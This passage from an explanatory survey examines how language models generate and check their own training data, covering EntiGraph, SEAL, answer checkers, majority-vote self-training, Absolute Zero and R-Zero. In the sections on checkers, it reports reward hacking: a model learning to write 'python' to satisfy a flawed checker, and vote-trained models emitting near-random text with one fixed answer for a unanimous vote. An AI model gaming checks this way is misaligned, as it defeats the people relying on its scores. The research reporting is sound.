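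The practical alternative is to leave the model's weights unchanged and use a search system to add relevant passages to its prompt. Llama scored 60.35% this way, without the extra training. EntiGraph alone therefore gave about 80% as much improvement as search. Combining the two gave 62.60%, a small improvement over search alone that required a great deal of extra training.

### Who wrote the data

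In the main experiment, GPT-4 Turbo generated the 455 million tokens, and a much weaker model learned from them. The tokens are therefore not self-generated data by the definition used here, and some of the gain could have come from distillation.

Two results suggest that distillation was not the main cause. Without the documents, GPT-4 answered only 51.30% of the questions correctly, so the smaller model, which scored higher, can't have learned all its answers from GPT-4's existing knowledge. (With the documents, GPT-4 scored 86.09%.) Yang and colleagues also repeated the experiment using 334 million tokens written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of the same size and family as the learner. Accuracy was lower than with the same amount of GPT-4's text, but it rose at the same rate as the amount of text grew.

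The second experiment comes close to self-generation, but the text came from a model related to the learner rather than an earlier version of it. The result suggests that a model can write useful study material for models of similar ability if it can see the source text. The writing model's strength still matters for accuracy, and probably for whether the text is true. Yang and colleagues checked 150 random sentences from the GPT-4 text by hand. About half were subjective, and almost all of the rest were factually correct. That leaves only about 75 checkable sentences, too few to rule out an error rate of a few per cent. Yang and colleagues also warn that text generated from a research paper might contain more mistakes than text generated from the fairly simple articles in QuALITY.

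### The limit of rewriting

Yang and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain how a language model can learn more from text derived from a source than from the source itself. In it, the source covers V entities and states the relation from one entity to another with probability λ/V, so each entity has about λ stated relations. A language model trained on the source memorises only these relations.

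EntiGraph then draws two entities x and y at random and looks for a chain of stated relations leading from x to y. If it finds one, it writes down the relation between x and every entity along the chain, including y, and the model memorises those too. If the source links A to B in one chapter and B to C in another, the model can now learn the link from A to C. The share of all pairs that the model knows grows steadily at first, then ever more slowly, and levels off at about

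(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1))

Here ρ is the probability that the chains starting from a random entity soon run out. With 1,000 entities and λ = 2, the source contains only 0.2% of the possible relations. The equation gives ρ ≈ 0.20, so rewriting can eventually raise the share to about 63%. Nearly all the remaining pairs have no chain between them, so further rewriting cannot connect them.

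A curve of this shape closely fits the measured accuracies up to 455 million tokens. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula is flexible and many learning processes slow down in a similar way. The model also assumes that every chain yields a true relation, which is often false for real facts.

### SEAL

In EntiGraph, people decided what kind of text would be useful. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to find what kind of text a model learns from best. In their system, SEAL, the model writes "self-edits", which contain its own training data and, in some experiments, the settings for training on that data.

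In each round of training on factual knowledge, the model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads 50 short passages from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions, and writes five lists of implications for each passage. For each list, the developers fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on the passage and the list, then ask the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. The copy's score is the reward for that list. The developers then train the model to produce the best list for each passage. They discard the temporary copies, so over the rounds the model gets better at writing these lists, whatever the subject.

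This data is self-generated in the strict sense, and the check on it is unusually direct because it measures whether the data taught the model anything. But the passages, questions and reference answers all come from outside the model. Zweiger and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method to texts that come with questions, and suggest that the model could write the questions itself while it has the passage in view.

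Without any training on the passages, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on a passage alone gave 33.5%, and adding implications the model had written itself gave 39.7%. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, it reached 47.0%. Implications written by GPT-4.1, a far larger model, gave 46.3%.

That last comparison is the best-known result of the paper, but it shows rough equality at most. The test had 974 questions, so the gap of 0.7 percentage points comes to about seven of them. SEAL had also practised on questions of this type, whereas GPT-4.1 simply followed an instruction to list implications. A different instruction changed the scores more than the reinforcement learning did in some cases:

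| Instruction to the model | Before reinforcement learning | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage in several ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Turn the passage into questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

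Asking the model to rewrite the passage, without any reinforcement learning, worked better than asking it for implications after two rounds of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still improved results with every instruction, which is better evidence for the method than the narrow win over GPT-4.1.

The results are less settled when a model has to learn 200 passages at once. One version of the paper gives 43.8% for SEAL and 39.4% for GPT-4.1's data. A later summary, SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), gives 58.2% for SEAL and 59.4% for GPT-4.1's data. SLT Creative is not a strong source, but *SPA* (2026), a paper on a rival method, also reports 58.2% for SEAL's setting of five generated texts per passage, and higher accuracy with 27. At this scale, it is therefore doubtful that a small model writes better study material for itself than GPT-4.1 does.

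Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, which require the model to infer a rule from a few examples. In each self-edit, the model chose how to create more examples, such as by rotating or reflecting the given ones, and which training settings to use. The success rate rose from 20% without reinforcement learning to 72.5% with it. A configuration designed by people reached 100%. The test covered only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the small model could solve them under good settings.

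### What SEAL costs and what it forgets

Scoring a self-edit means fine-tuning and testing a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds, while checking a mathematical answer against a known result takes almost no time. The researchers tested each self-edit three times to reduce the effect of chance. Each round on 50 passages required 750 trials and took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. The computation is modest for a few hundred passages, but a collection the size of the web would need a reward that is far faster to compute.

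Forgetting is a harder problem for a model that is supposed to keep learning. The researchers gave SEAL a series of passages, updated the same model after each one, and retested it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages fell gradually as the updates accumulated, though it never collapsed completely. SEAL's reward does not measure this loss, because it covers only questions about the current passage. In VentureBeat's *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL*, Pari says that reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning and might be combined with SEAL in new ways. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising updates that damage earlier knowledge, which would require the developers to keep testing that knowledge.

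### Letting the model choose the format

SEAL's model filled in templates that people had written, such as "list implications" or "rewrite the passage". *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) had a model, Qwen3-8B, write the templates too. In each round, the model proposed five templates, each with an instruction for producing data and a set of training settings. It then applied them to 50 passages, and the researchers trained it on the templates and texts that had raised the scores most.

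When it chose its own study methods, the model wrote strange templates that asked for metaphors (such as "X is like a gear in a machine"), conditional statements and paradoxes. Accuracy on 200 test passages stayed between 26% and 29%, about the same as with SEAL's instruction to list implications. The best human template, which asked for rewrites, started at 50.3%.

A second version of the system showed the model an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far. Its first test template set the learning rate too high, and accuracy fell to 4.4%. Two rounds later, accuracy reached 45.1% with a template that asked for paraphrases in several formats followed by implications. But the archive had started with SEAL's own templates, and the successful template was largely a mixture of the best two, which no template from the model ever displaced. Accuracy then fell to 36.5%, and the five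 templates proposed in each round became nearly identical.

The human rewriting template also got worse with training, from 50.3% to 40.7% after four rounds, although it had improved in SEAL's experiments. Cheong and colleagues changed the model, the model that graded the answers and the number of texts kept for training, among other things, and left the original passage out of the training data. Any of these changes could explain the difference. The rewrites grew shorter over the rounds, so they suspect the model learned to leave facts out because that was safer. If so, including the original passage may have stabilized SEAL more than SEAL's scores show.

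### From single documents to pretraining

Yang and colleagues left open whether generated text could also improve ordinary pretraining without a stronger model to write it. Yang's dissertation addresses this with synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which relates whole documents, while EntiGraph relates entities within one document. The method pairs similar documents from the pretraining text and trains the model to write one when given the other, so the model learns from the relation between existing human texts. The model then writes new documents to train on.

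Other methods give more of the work to the model. In Active Reading, the model devises its own ways of studying each document. This method has generated a trillion tokens, over 2,000 times as many as the EntiGraph experiment. Self-improving pretraining uses a finished model to rewrite passages and judge continuations during a new model's pretraining. The new model can benefit from the finished model's skill but also depends on its judgement.

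### Knowledge graphs written by models

EntiGraph uses its graph mainly as a list of subjects to write about, but a model can also write out the full graph. Typically, it reads a passage, lists the entities, and records each stated relation as an entry such as (fluoride, strengthens, enamel). A further step merges different names for the same thing, so that "JFK" and "President Kennedy" become one entity. Developers can then write questions from chains of entries or train a model on the entries directly.

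A graph can be wrong as a whole even if every entry in it is well written and true. Suppose the merging step treats the city of Paris and the Trojan prince Paris as one entity. The entries (Paris, abducted, Helen) and (Paris, capital of, France) are both faithful to their sources, but the merged graph implies that the French capital abducted Helen. If 10 entries lead to each Paris and 15 lead away from each, and all 50 are true, the merged entity still lies on 600 two-step chains, half of which mix up the prince with the city.

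These errors are called structural hallucinations, and a checker that reads one entry at a time will miss them. Some are easy to catch with rules for the whole graph, for example that only people can abduct someone or that nothing can be part of itself through a chain of other parts. But a graph can satisfy every such rule and still place a town in the wrong country. Prose written with the source in view is less likely to contain these errors, because the writer can see which Paris the passage refers to.

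### What kind of knowledge this yields

Nearly all the measured gains in these experiments come from rearranging existing knowledge, since the source documents already contained the answers to the test questions. A company with a specialised archive may want nothing more than this.

The methods can also deduce things the source doesn't state. EntiGraph may connect two entities through a third, and SEAL's model may list an implication that isn't in the passage. But neither method can reliably tell a valid deduction from one that is only plausible. EntiGraph keeps everything the writing model produces. SEAL's reward depends on questions that the passage already answers, so a false implication can remain in the training data if it doesn't stop the model from answering them correctly.

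None of the methods can supply facts that need observation. If a source misreports a measurement, a hundred generated restatements will teach the model the wrong figure as effectively as they would the right one.

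## How generated data is checked before training

EntiGraph has no checker, but a loop meant to run for many rounds needs one. Checkers differ greatly in what their acceptance guarantees. The strongest is a proof checker, which accepts a theorem only if it follows from the axioms. The weakest is a model acting as judge, because its acceptance shows only that the judge approved the claim. Program runs, physical measurements, source documents and votes among samples fall in between, listed roughly from strongest to weakest.

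### Proofs, programs and measurements

A proof checker such as Lean takes a formal statement with a formal proof and confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It does not check whether the statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The schoolbook rule a − b + b = a therefore fails for natural numbers when a = 3 and b = 5, and a model could search for a proof forever. A misstatement can also make a theorem too easy to prove. Lean will accept a proof that every natural number below zero is prime, because there are no such numbers.

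*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an audit that reported 4,833 defects in five benchmarks, including statements that are vacuously true and statements that nobody could prove. The review also cites a system that translates answers into formal language before proving them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct. Checking a formal proof takes little work, so most of the work and most of the risk are in the translation.

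Running a program usually takes seconds but, as with the function for the second-largest number, checks its behaviour only on the inputs tried. In 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated search found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. A language model wrote tests to close such gaps, but 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the correct repair.

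Developers can also run a program that compares a model's final answer with a known one. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these programs accept are right, but they reject 7% to 14% of right answers, often because the notation differs (0.5 instead of 1/2). On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. Because they check only the final answer, they also accept lucky guesses.

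Physical measurement of a real sample or experiment is the only one of these checkers that can supply facts nobody has observed before. A measurement shows only what happened to one sample under one set of conditions, to within the instrument's error. An impurity can shift an alloy's melting point, and a drug that works in one group of patients may fail in another. Measurements are also slow: a computer can test thousands of programs in the time a laboratory needs to melt one alloy, and a clinical trial can take years.

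### Sources, votes and judges

Developers can check a factual claim against a document they trust, which is the nearest substitute for a measurement. *Empowering Self-Learning of LLMs* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) does this with Wikipedia passages, in a method called SKE-Learn. A model with 8 billion parameters reads a passage and writes a question about it. Then, without seeing the passage, it writes down relevant facts and uses them to answer the question. It scores the facts from 0 to 10 against the passage, and scores the reasoning separately. The developers train on outputs that score at least 8.

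Over four rounds, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 52.79% to 56.54%. GPT-4 did the scoring in the first round, which produced about 1.6 points of the 3.75-point gain. A comparison model trained on reasoning it had scored without any source reached 49.88%, while the original model with ordinary prompts reached 49.06%. The comparison model also skipped the step of writing down facts, so the lack of a source may not fully explain its lower accuracy. Checking against a source passage requires an extra model run per item and shows whether the item agrees with the passage. It misses errors in the passage and cannot settle anything the passage doesn't mention.

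A vote needs no source. The model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If each of N answers is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that more than half are right is

Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k > N/2

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of N. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, this chance approaches 1 as N grows, provided p is above 0.5. If p is 60%, a majority of 25 answers is right about 85% of the time. If p is 40%, right answers form a majority only about 15% of the time. A model that is right 60% of the time overall may have a p of 95% on some questions and 10% on others, and on the hard questions extra votes make a popular wrong answer more certain to win. A vote therefore certifies only that an answer is the model's favourite. It is cheap in reinforcement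 learning, where developers draw many answers per question anyway, but it requires answers short enough to compare.

A model acting as judge can assess almost anything, including essays and informal proofs, given the item and some instructions. Each assessment takes one or more model runs. In a comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Some judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon. One scoring model instead leaned towards rejecting, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of right ones.

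### How much of the accepted data is true

Checking errors do more damage when good items are rare, as in Gwern's daydreaming loop. Suppose a model writes 10,000 hypotheses, of which 2% are true and new and the rest are false. If a checker accepts 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, it keeps 190 true hypotheses and 490 false ones, so only 28% of those are true. A single experiment on each hypothesis could leave a similar mixture, because the usual threshold for statistical significance is also 5%.

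A second check with the same error rates but independent errors would leave about 181 true hypotheses and 25 false ones, raising the share of true ones to 88%. If the second check always repeats half of the first one's false acceptances, about 257 false hypotheses remain and the share is only 41%. If it repeats every verdict, the share does not change.

Checking twice with the same model risks repeating the same errors, and adding other models may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. A weak judge makes the problem far worse, since with the 33.6% and 16.2% error rates above, less than 5% of the accepted hypotheses would be true.

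### The generation–verification gap

A model's checks on its own answers are useful only if there is a generation–verification gap, which Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned into a measurable quantity. Let f(y | x) be the probability that a generator f gives response y to question x, and J(f) its average score, for example its accuracy. A verifier g gives each response a rating û(x, y), and a rule w turns ratings into weights, such as 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Filtering then produces a new distribution

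f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(û(x, y))

and the gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f)

In self-improvement, the same model generates the answers (f) and checks them (g). Suppose half of its answers to a question are right, and its check accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Two thirds of the accepted answers are then right, up from half, so the gap is about 17 percentage points. The relative gap divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain. If accuracy on a question rises from 90% to 95%, the gap is 5 points and the relative gap is 50%, because the largest possible gain is 10 points.

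Song and colleagues had each model generate 128 responses to each question and then check them. The table shows results for four sizes of Qwen-2, an open model family, on school mathematics (GSM8K), trivia (Natural Questions) and 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, with gaps in percentage points. The checking method varied with the task.

| | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
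| Mathematics: accuracy | 26.2% | 48.8% | 76.4% | 81.7% |
| Mathematics: gap | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Mathematics: relative gap | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.7% | 14.3% |
| Trivia: accuracy | 6.5% | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Trivia: gap | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku: accuracy | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Sudoku: gap | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

In mathematics the relative gap grew with model size, although the growth was less regular in some other families. Only a few of the largest models gained anything on Sudoku, even though checking a finished grid is far easier than filling one in. A particular model may still be unable to check answers that are easy to check in principle.

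On trivia questions, a model that can't produce the answer usually can't recognise it either. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports an exception in eight open models, which were trained on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested throughout. The models could tell true statements from false ones before they could produce the answers, and they kept this ability longer than recall when training moved on to other subjects. The gap between recognition and recall usually closed with enough training on a fact. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap for real share prices and basketball scores. It was larger for older events, which presumably appear less often in training data.

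These results don't contradict the near-zero gaps on trivia, because Davidson and colleagues mainly tested whether models accept or reject answers supplied from outside, while Song and colleagues tested whether models can filter their own. Davidson and colleagues also found that when they replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. In a loop whose facts change, a model that judges answers this way would let outdated facts back into the training data.

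The gap also shrinks over repeated rounds of filtering and training. Song and colleagues ran several rounds on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap was almost zero after two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. By then, most of the remaining errors pass the model's own check.

### Whether the filter limits the result

An earlier, informal version of this argument appears in *Bootstrapping Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong by harsimony (2022). The post describes a hypothetical model that writes short stories and trains on the ones a filter selects. The model would improve until the filter could no longer distinguish its good stories from its very good ones, so the quality of the filter would limit how good the model could become.

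Gwern objected in the comments that the filter matters less than the source of new information. A Go program can keep improving because the rules of the game determine which moves work. A vote among a model's own answers adds no new information and, in his view, works only once, by bringing out an ability the model already had. harsimony replied that in self-play the opponent is the filter. This filter works well because the opponent is always about as strong as the player. If the opponent always lost or always won, the results wouldn't show which strategies were better.

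Song and colleagues' experiments support the idea of a bound. When they filtered a 7-billion-parameter model's answers by checking them against the true solutions, repeated training did not reduce the share of problems the model could solve when given many attempts. When a 72-billion-parameter model did the checking instead, that share fell, because on some questions the smaller model settled on wrong answers that the larger one accepted.

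But random errors need not set such a bound. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are right, and a very poor checker accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, making its errors at random each time. Each round of filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by 60/40, or 1.5. After ten rounds the odds are about 58 to 1, so more than 98% of the answers are right. If the checker instead always accepts one particular wrong answer, the ratio of that answer to right ones grows every round.

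The studies that Gupta and Joshi review show a similar difference. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model's accuracy on a mathematics test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% under correct rewards. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%. In a separate experiment, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write the word, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A checker's errors therefore limit the result mainly when they are consistent and the model can learn to trigger them. Measuring the checker's overall error rate before training may do little to reveal such errors.

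### Training on a majority vote

A vote among samples has a consistent error of this kind, since it accepts any mistake the model makes often enough. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested training with the vote as the only source of reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each mathematics problem 32 times, and each answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

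At first this worked well. On two of three sets of training problems, the best results roughly matched training with the true answers, and on all three the model's accuracy on unseen tests about doubled at its peak. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training with true answers kept improving. The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guarantees a unanimous vote.

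*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder form in which the reasoning stays largely orderly but the model inserts a wrong but consistent answer at the end. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this type of reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. This is the extreme case of the sharpening that Huang, Block and colleagues described.

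Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse:

- Stop training at the peak, which a small set of problems with known answers can reveal. Holding out 1% of DAPO was enough.
- Take the votes once, from the original model, and keep those answers fixed. Training was much more stable, with similar accuracy.
- Train only on the easiest third of the problems. The share of votes for the winning answer can identify them, so this needs no known answers.

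The first remedy brings outside information into the training loop, and the other two restrict what the model can learn. Later methods try to keep the correct answer from disappearing. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes one that detects when this is happening and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. Rewarding varied answers can also help, but *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that a reward for variety that treats all answers alike doesn't change their ranking, so a correct answer in the minority may survive but can't overtake a wrong majority.

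### Random and spurious rewards

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts that Qwen2.5-Math models improved considerably on standard tests even when researchers gave rewards at random, for format alone, or for wrong answers. Shafayat and colleagues used a model from this family in all their experiments, so some of the early success of majority voting may have had little to do with the vote itself.

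In the idealised calculation for unfiltered samples, the effects of random rewards would also cancel out. Actual training differs in several ways. For example, algorithms often "clip" updates, which limits how far one step can change the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards combined with clipping mainly change how varied the model's output is. It also notes that Qwen-Math's scores depend heavily on the prompt's format, so a prompt that lowers the starting score can make the gain look larger.

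*Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that such training makes the model retrieve answers it memorised in pretraining. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a broader account based on an OLMo-2 model, from a different model family. The researchers gave random rewards for responses to meaningless strings of tokens and found that the results differed sharply depending on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the string. They suggest that the instruction draws out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce.

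The explanations are compatible, and the question remains open. A higher score after training does not by itself show that the checker worked, so researchers also need a comparison run with random rewards, preferably on more than one family of models.

### Models trained to check proofs

A model that judges its own output may favour it. Song and colleagues had models score their own answers from 1 to 10, and 10 was the most common score for every model they plotted. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model asked to write and assess a proof in the same response tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. This is clear evidence of leniency, but to show self-preference, researchers would also have to compare these scores with the ones the model gives to equally good work by others.

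Shao and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained a stricter judge for informal proofs, which Lean can't read. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed).
2. They trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and predict the score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the predicted score and s the mathematicians' score.
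3. A verifier could earn that reward by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. The mathematicians therefore graded some of its analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned from these grades to check whether the reported flaws were real. Its verdict became part of the verifier's reward.
4. They trained a proof-writing model on the verifier's scores. The model also had to assess its own proof, and the quality of this assessment carried 24% of the weight in the reward, so admitting an error paid better than denying it.

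The average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but these scores came from the same meta-verifier that supplied part of the training reward.

As the writing model improves, its errors become harder to find. Gupta and Joshi cite another verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. Shao and colleagues dealt with this by running the verifier many times on each new proof and having the meta-verifier check any flaws it reported. If enough confirmed analyses gave the proof the same lowest score, that score became its label. If no analysis found a real flaw, the label was 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. The verifier could therefore improve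 along with the writing model, so harsimony's upper bound could move.

The final model both wrote and checked proofs. Mathematicians marked its best work and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each one. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

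Repeated checks are good at catching flaws that the model notices only occasionally. If it spots a certain flaw 10% of the time, 64 independent attempts have a 99.9% chance of finding it. But if the model never notices that kind of flaw, all 64 will miss it. The mathematicians' marks are therefore much better evidence than the model's own scores.

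## Training on problems the model sets itself

DeepSeek's proof-writing model graded much of its own work, but it practised on contest problems that people had written. Earlier self-training depended on people in the same way. In STaR, a method from 2022, a model wrote out its reasoning for questions with known answers. Developers trained it on the reasoning that led to right answers, then repeated the process. With this method, a model keeps learning from a question only while it gets the answer right sometimes but not always, so developers have to keep finding new questions of suitable difficulty.

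In self-play, the model both sets problems, as the proposer, and answers them, as the solver. Ideally the problems get harder as the solver improves, just as a chess program that plays itself faces a stronger opponent as it improves. But the model also needs some way to find out the correct answers.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, got around this by building every question from a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

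- Deduction: the solver predicts the output from the program and the input. For `sorted(xs)[-2]` and `[4, 9, 7]`, the answer is 7.
- Abduction: the solver finds an input that makes the program return a given output. For an output of 7, `[4, 9, 7]` is right, but so is `[7, 8]`.
- Induction: the solver sees some inputs and outputs with a short message about the program, and writes a program that must also work on hidden examples.

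For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python computes the output. For induction, it takes a stored program and writes new inputs and the message. In both cases, the proposer can pose a problem without being able to solve it. The trouble with `[9, 9, 4]` does not arise in deduction, because the solver only has to predict what the program returns, which is 9. It can arise in induction, where nothing checks the message. If the message describes the output as the second-largest value, a solver that follows it correctly will fail a hidden example whose output is 9.

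Before accepting a task, the system runs the program to confirm that it returns something without an error. It rejects programs that use certain packages that could damage the system. It also runs each program twice and discards it if the outputs differ, since a task with a random output has no single right answer, though a program that tosses a fair coin would still pass this check half the time. Accepted tasks go into a store, and the proposer's prompt includes a few of them each time, with an instruction to write something different. The researchers supplied only one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

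The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − r̄ if 0 < r̄ < 1, and 0 otherwise

With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task solved once, 0.5 for one solved four times, and zero for one solved every time or never. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a preference for moderate difficulty, although the reward is highest for the hardest tasks that the solver manages at all. Allowing for chance helps reconcile the two descriptions. If the solver succeeds with probability p on each of eight attempts, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26%. At 5%, the solver usually fails all eight times, and the average reward drops to about 0.29.

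The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. A single model plays both roles and learns from both rewards.

### Scores before and after

Zhao and colleagues tested the models on three sets of programming problems and six of mathematics problems. The table gives average percentage scores before and after training.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
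|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

Every Qwen model improved most in mathematics, although the training tasks were all about programs. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model beat every comparable model trained on human-written problems. The best of those scored 48.6% overall after training on 57,000 problems. But that model started from the general Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8% from the same starting point. The claim to have surpassed human data therefore depends partly on the choice of starting model.

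Learning to set problems contributed surprisingly little. When the researchers trained only the solver and left the proposer as it was, the general 7B model still reached 45.4%. Scores were lower when they removed the stored examples from the proposer's prompt (43.8%) or trained on deduction alone (43.3%). Most of the improvement therefore came from practising on varied tasks with reliable answers, which an untrained proposer could already write.

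### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" means Zhao and colleagues gave the model no human-written problems for this stage of training. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code in pretraining, and people chose the programming language and the three kinds of task. The improvement also depended heavily on the starting model. Llama gained 3.2 points, while the Qwen Coder model of similar size gained 10.2.

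Some of the gain may also come from sharpening abilities the base model already had. Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7B model scores 37.0% on the same mathematics tests, not far below the Absolute Zero models, and much of the ability may therefore have been easy to bring out. Related Qwen models improve even with random rewards, so a comparison run with such rewards would help to show how much the model learned from the tasks themselves.

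Wingard, writing on LessWrong, describes an independent five-day reproduction by a team of three at ARENA, an AI safety training programme. They used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and limited the tasks to one narrow family of functions from modular arithmetic. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points. But for most of that time the proposer failed to format its problems correctly, and the solver practised on problems the team had generated in advance. When the proposer learned the format, around step 180, accuracy dropped. The experiment therefore supports practice on checkable problems, but provides little evidence about whether a model can usefully write them.

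### R-Zero and its answers by majority vote

Most questions don't come with a program that computes the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote instead, with no outside check on mathematical correctness. It trains two copies of a model in turn, one as proposer and one as solver. The solver answers each question several times, and s is the share of its answers that match the most common one. The proposer's reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s, less a penalty for wording that resembles other questions in the same batch. Before the penalty, the reward is 0.5 if five of ten answers agree and 0.1 if nine agree.

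The trained proposer then writes a large set of questions. The system keeps those with s between 0.3 and 0.8 and trains the solver to give the majority answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues report that after three rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base had gained 3.81 points on tests of general reasoning.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that longer training with R-Zero undid the early gains. They ran it for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks started at 46.17%, rose to 49.10% in the third round and fell to 34.60% by the tenth.

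To find out why, they had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, assess 200 questions from each round. It judged 76.5% of the questions well posed in the first round, but only 39.5% in the fifth and 49.0% in the tenth. In round ten, the majority answer was right for only 2.06% of the well-posed questions, so only about one in a hundred of all the questions generated in that round was both well posed and correctly labelled. The assessor makes mistakes, and it gave no credit for missing answers, but neither seems likely to explain so low a figure.

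R-Zero's filter made matters worse. Only 27.64% of the questions that passed it in round five were well posed. For example, a question might ask for the area of a triangle with sides of 3 and 4. A solver that assumes a right angle between those sides will answer 6, but other assumptions give other answers. If about half of the attempts give 6, the proposer earns nearly the maximum reward for a question that has no definite answer. This can't happen in Absolute Zero's deduction tasks, because running the program always determines the answer.

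Li, Huang and colleagues also tested how much the ill-posed questions affected training. They trained one copy of the 4B model on 1,273 generated questions, 507 of them ill posed, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired those 507. The first copy scored 46.54%, hardly better than the untrained model, and the second scored 49.91%. Ill-posed questions were therefore an important cause of the poor results, though they may not have been the only one.

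### Questions drawn from documents

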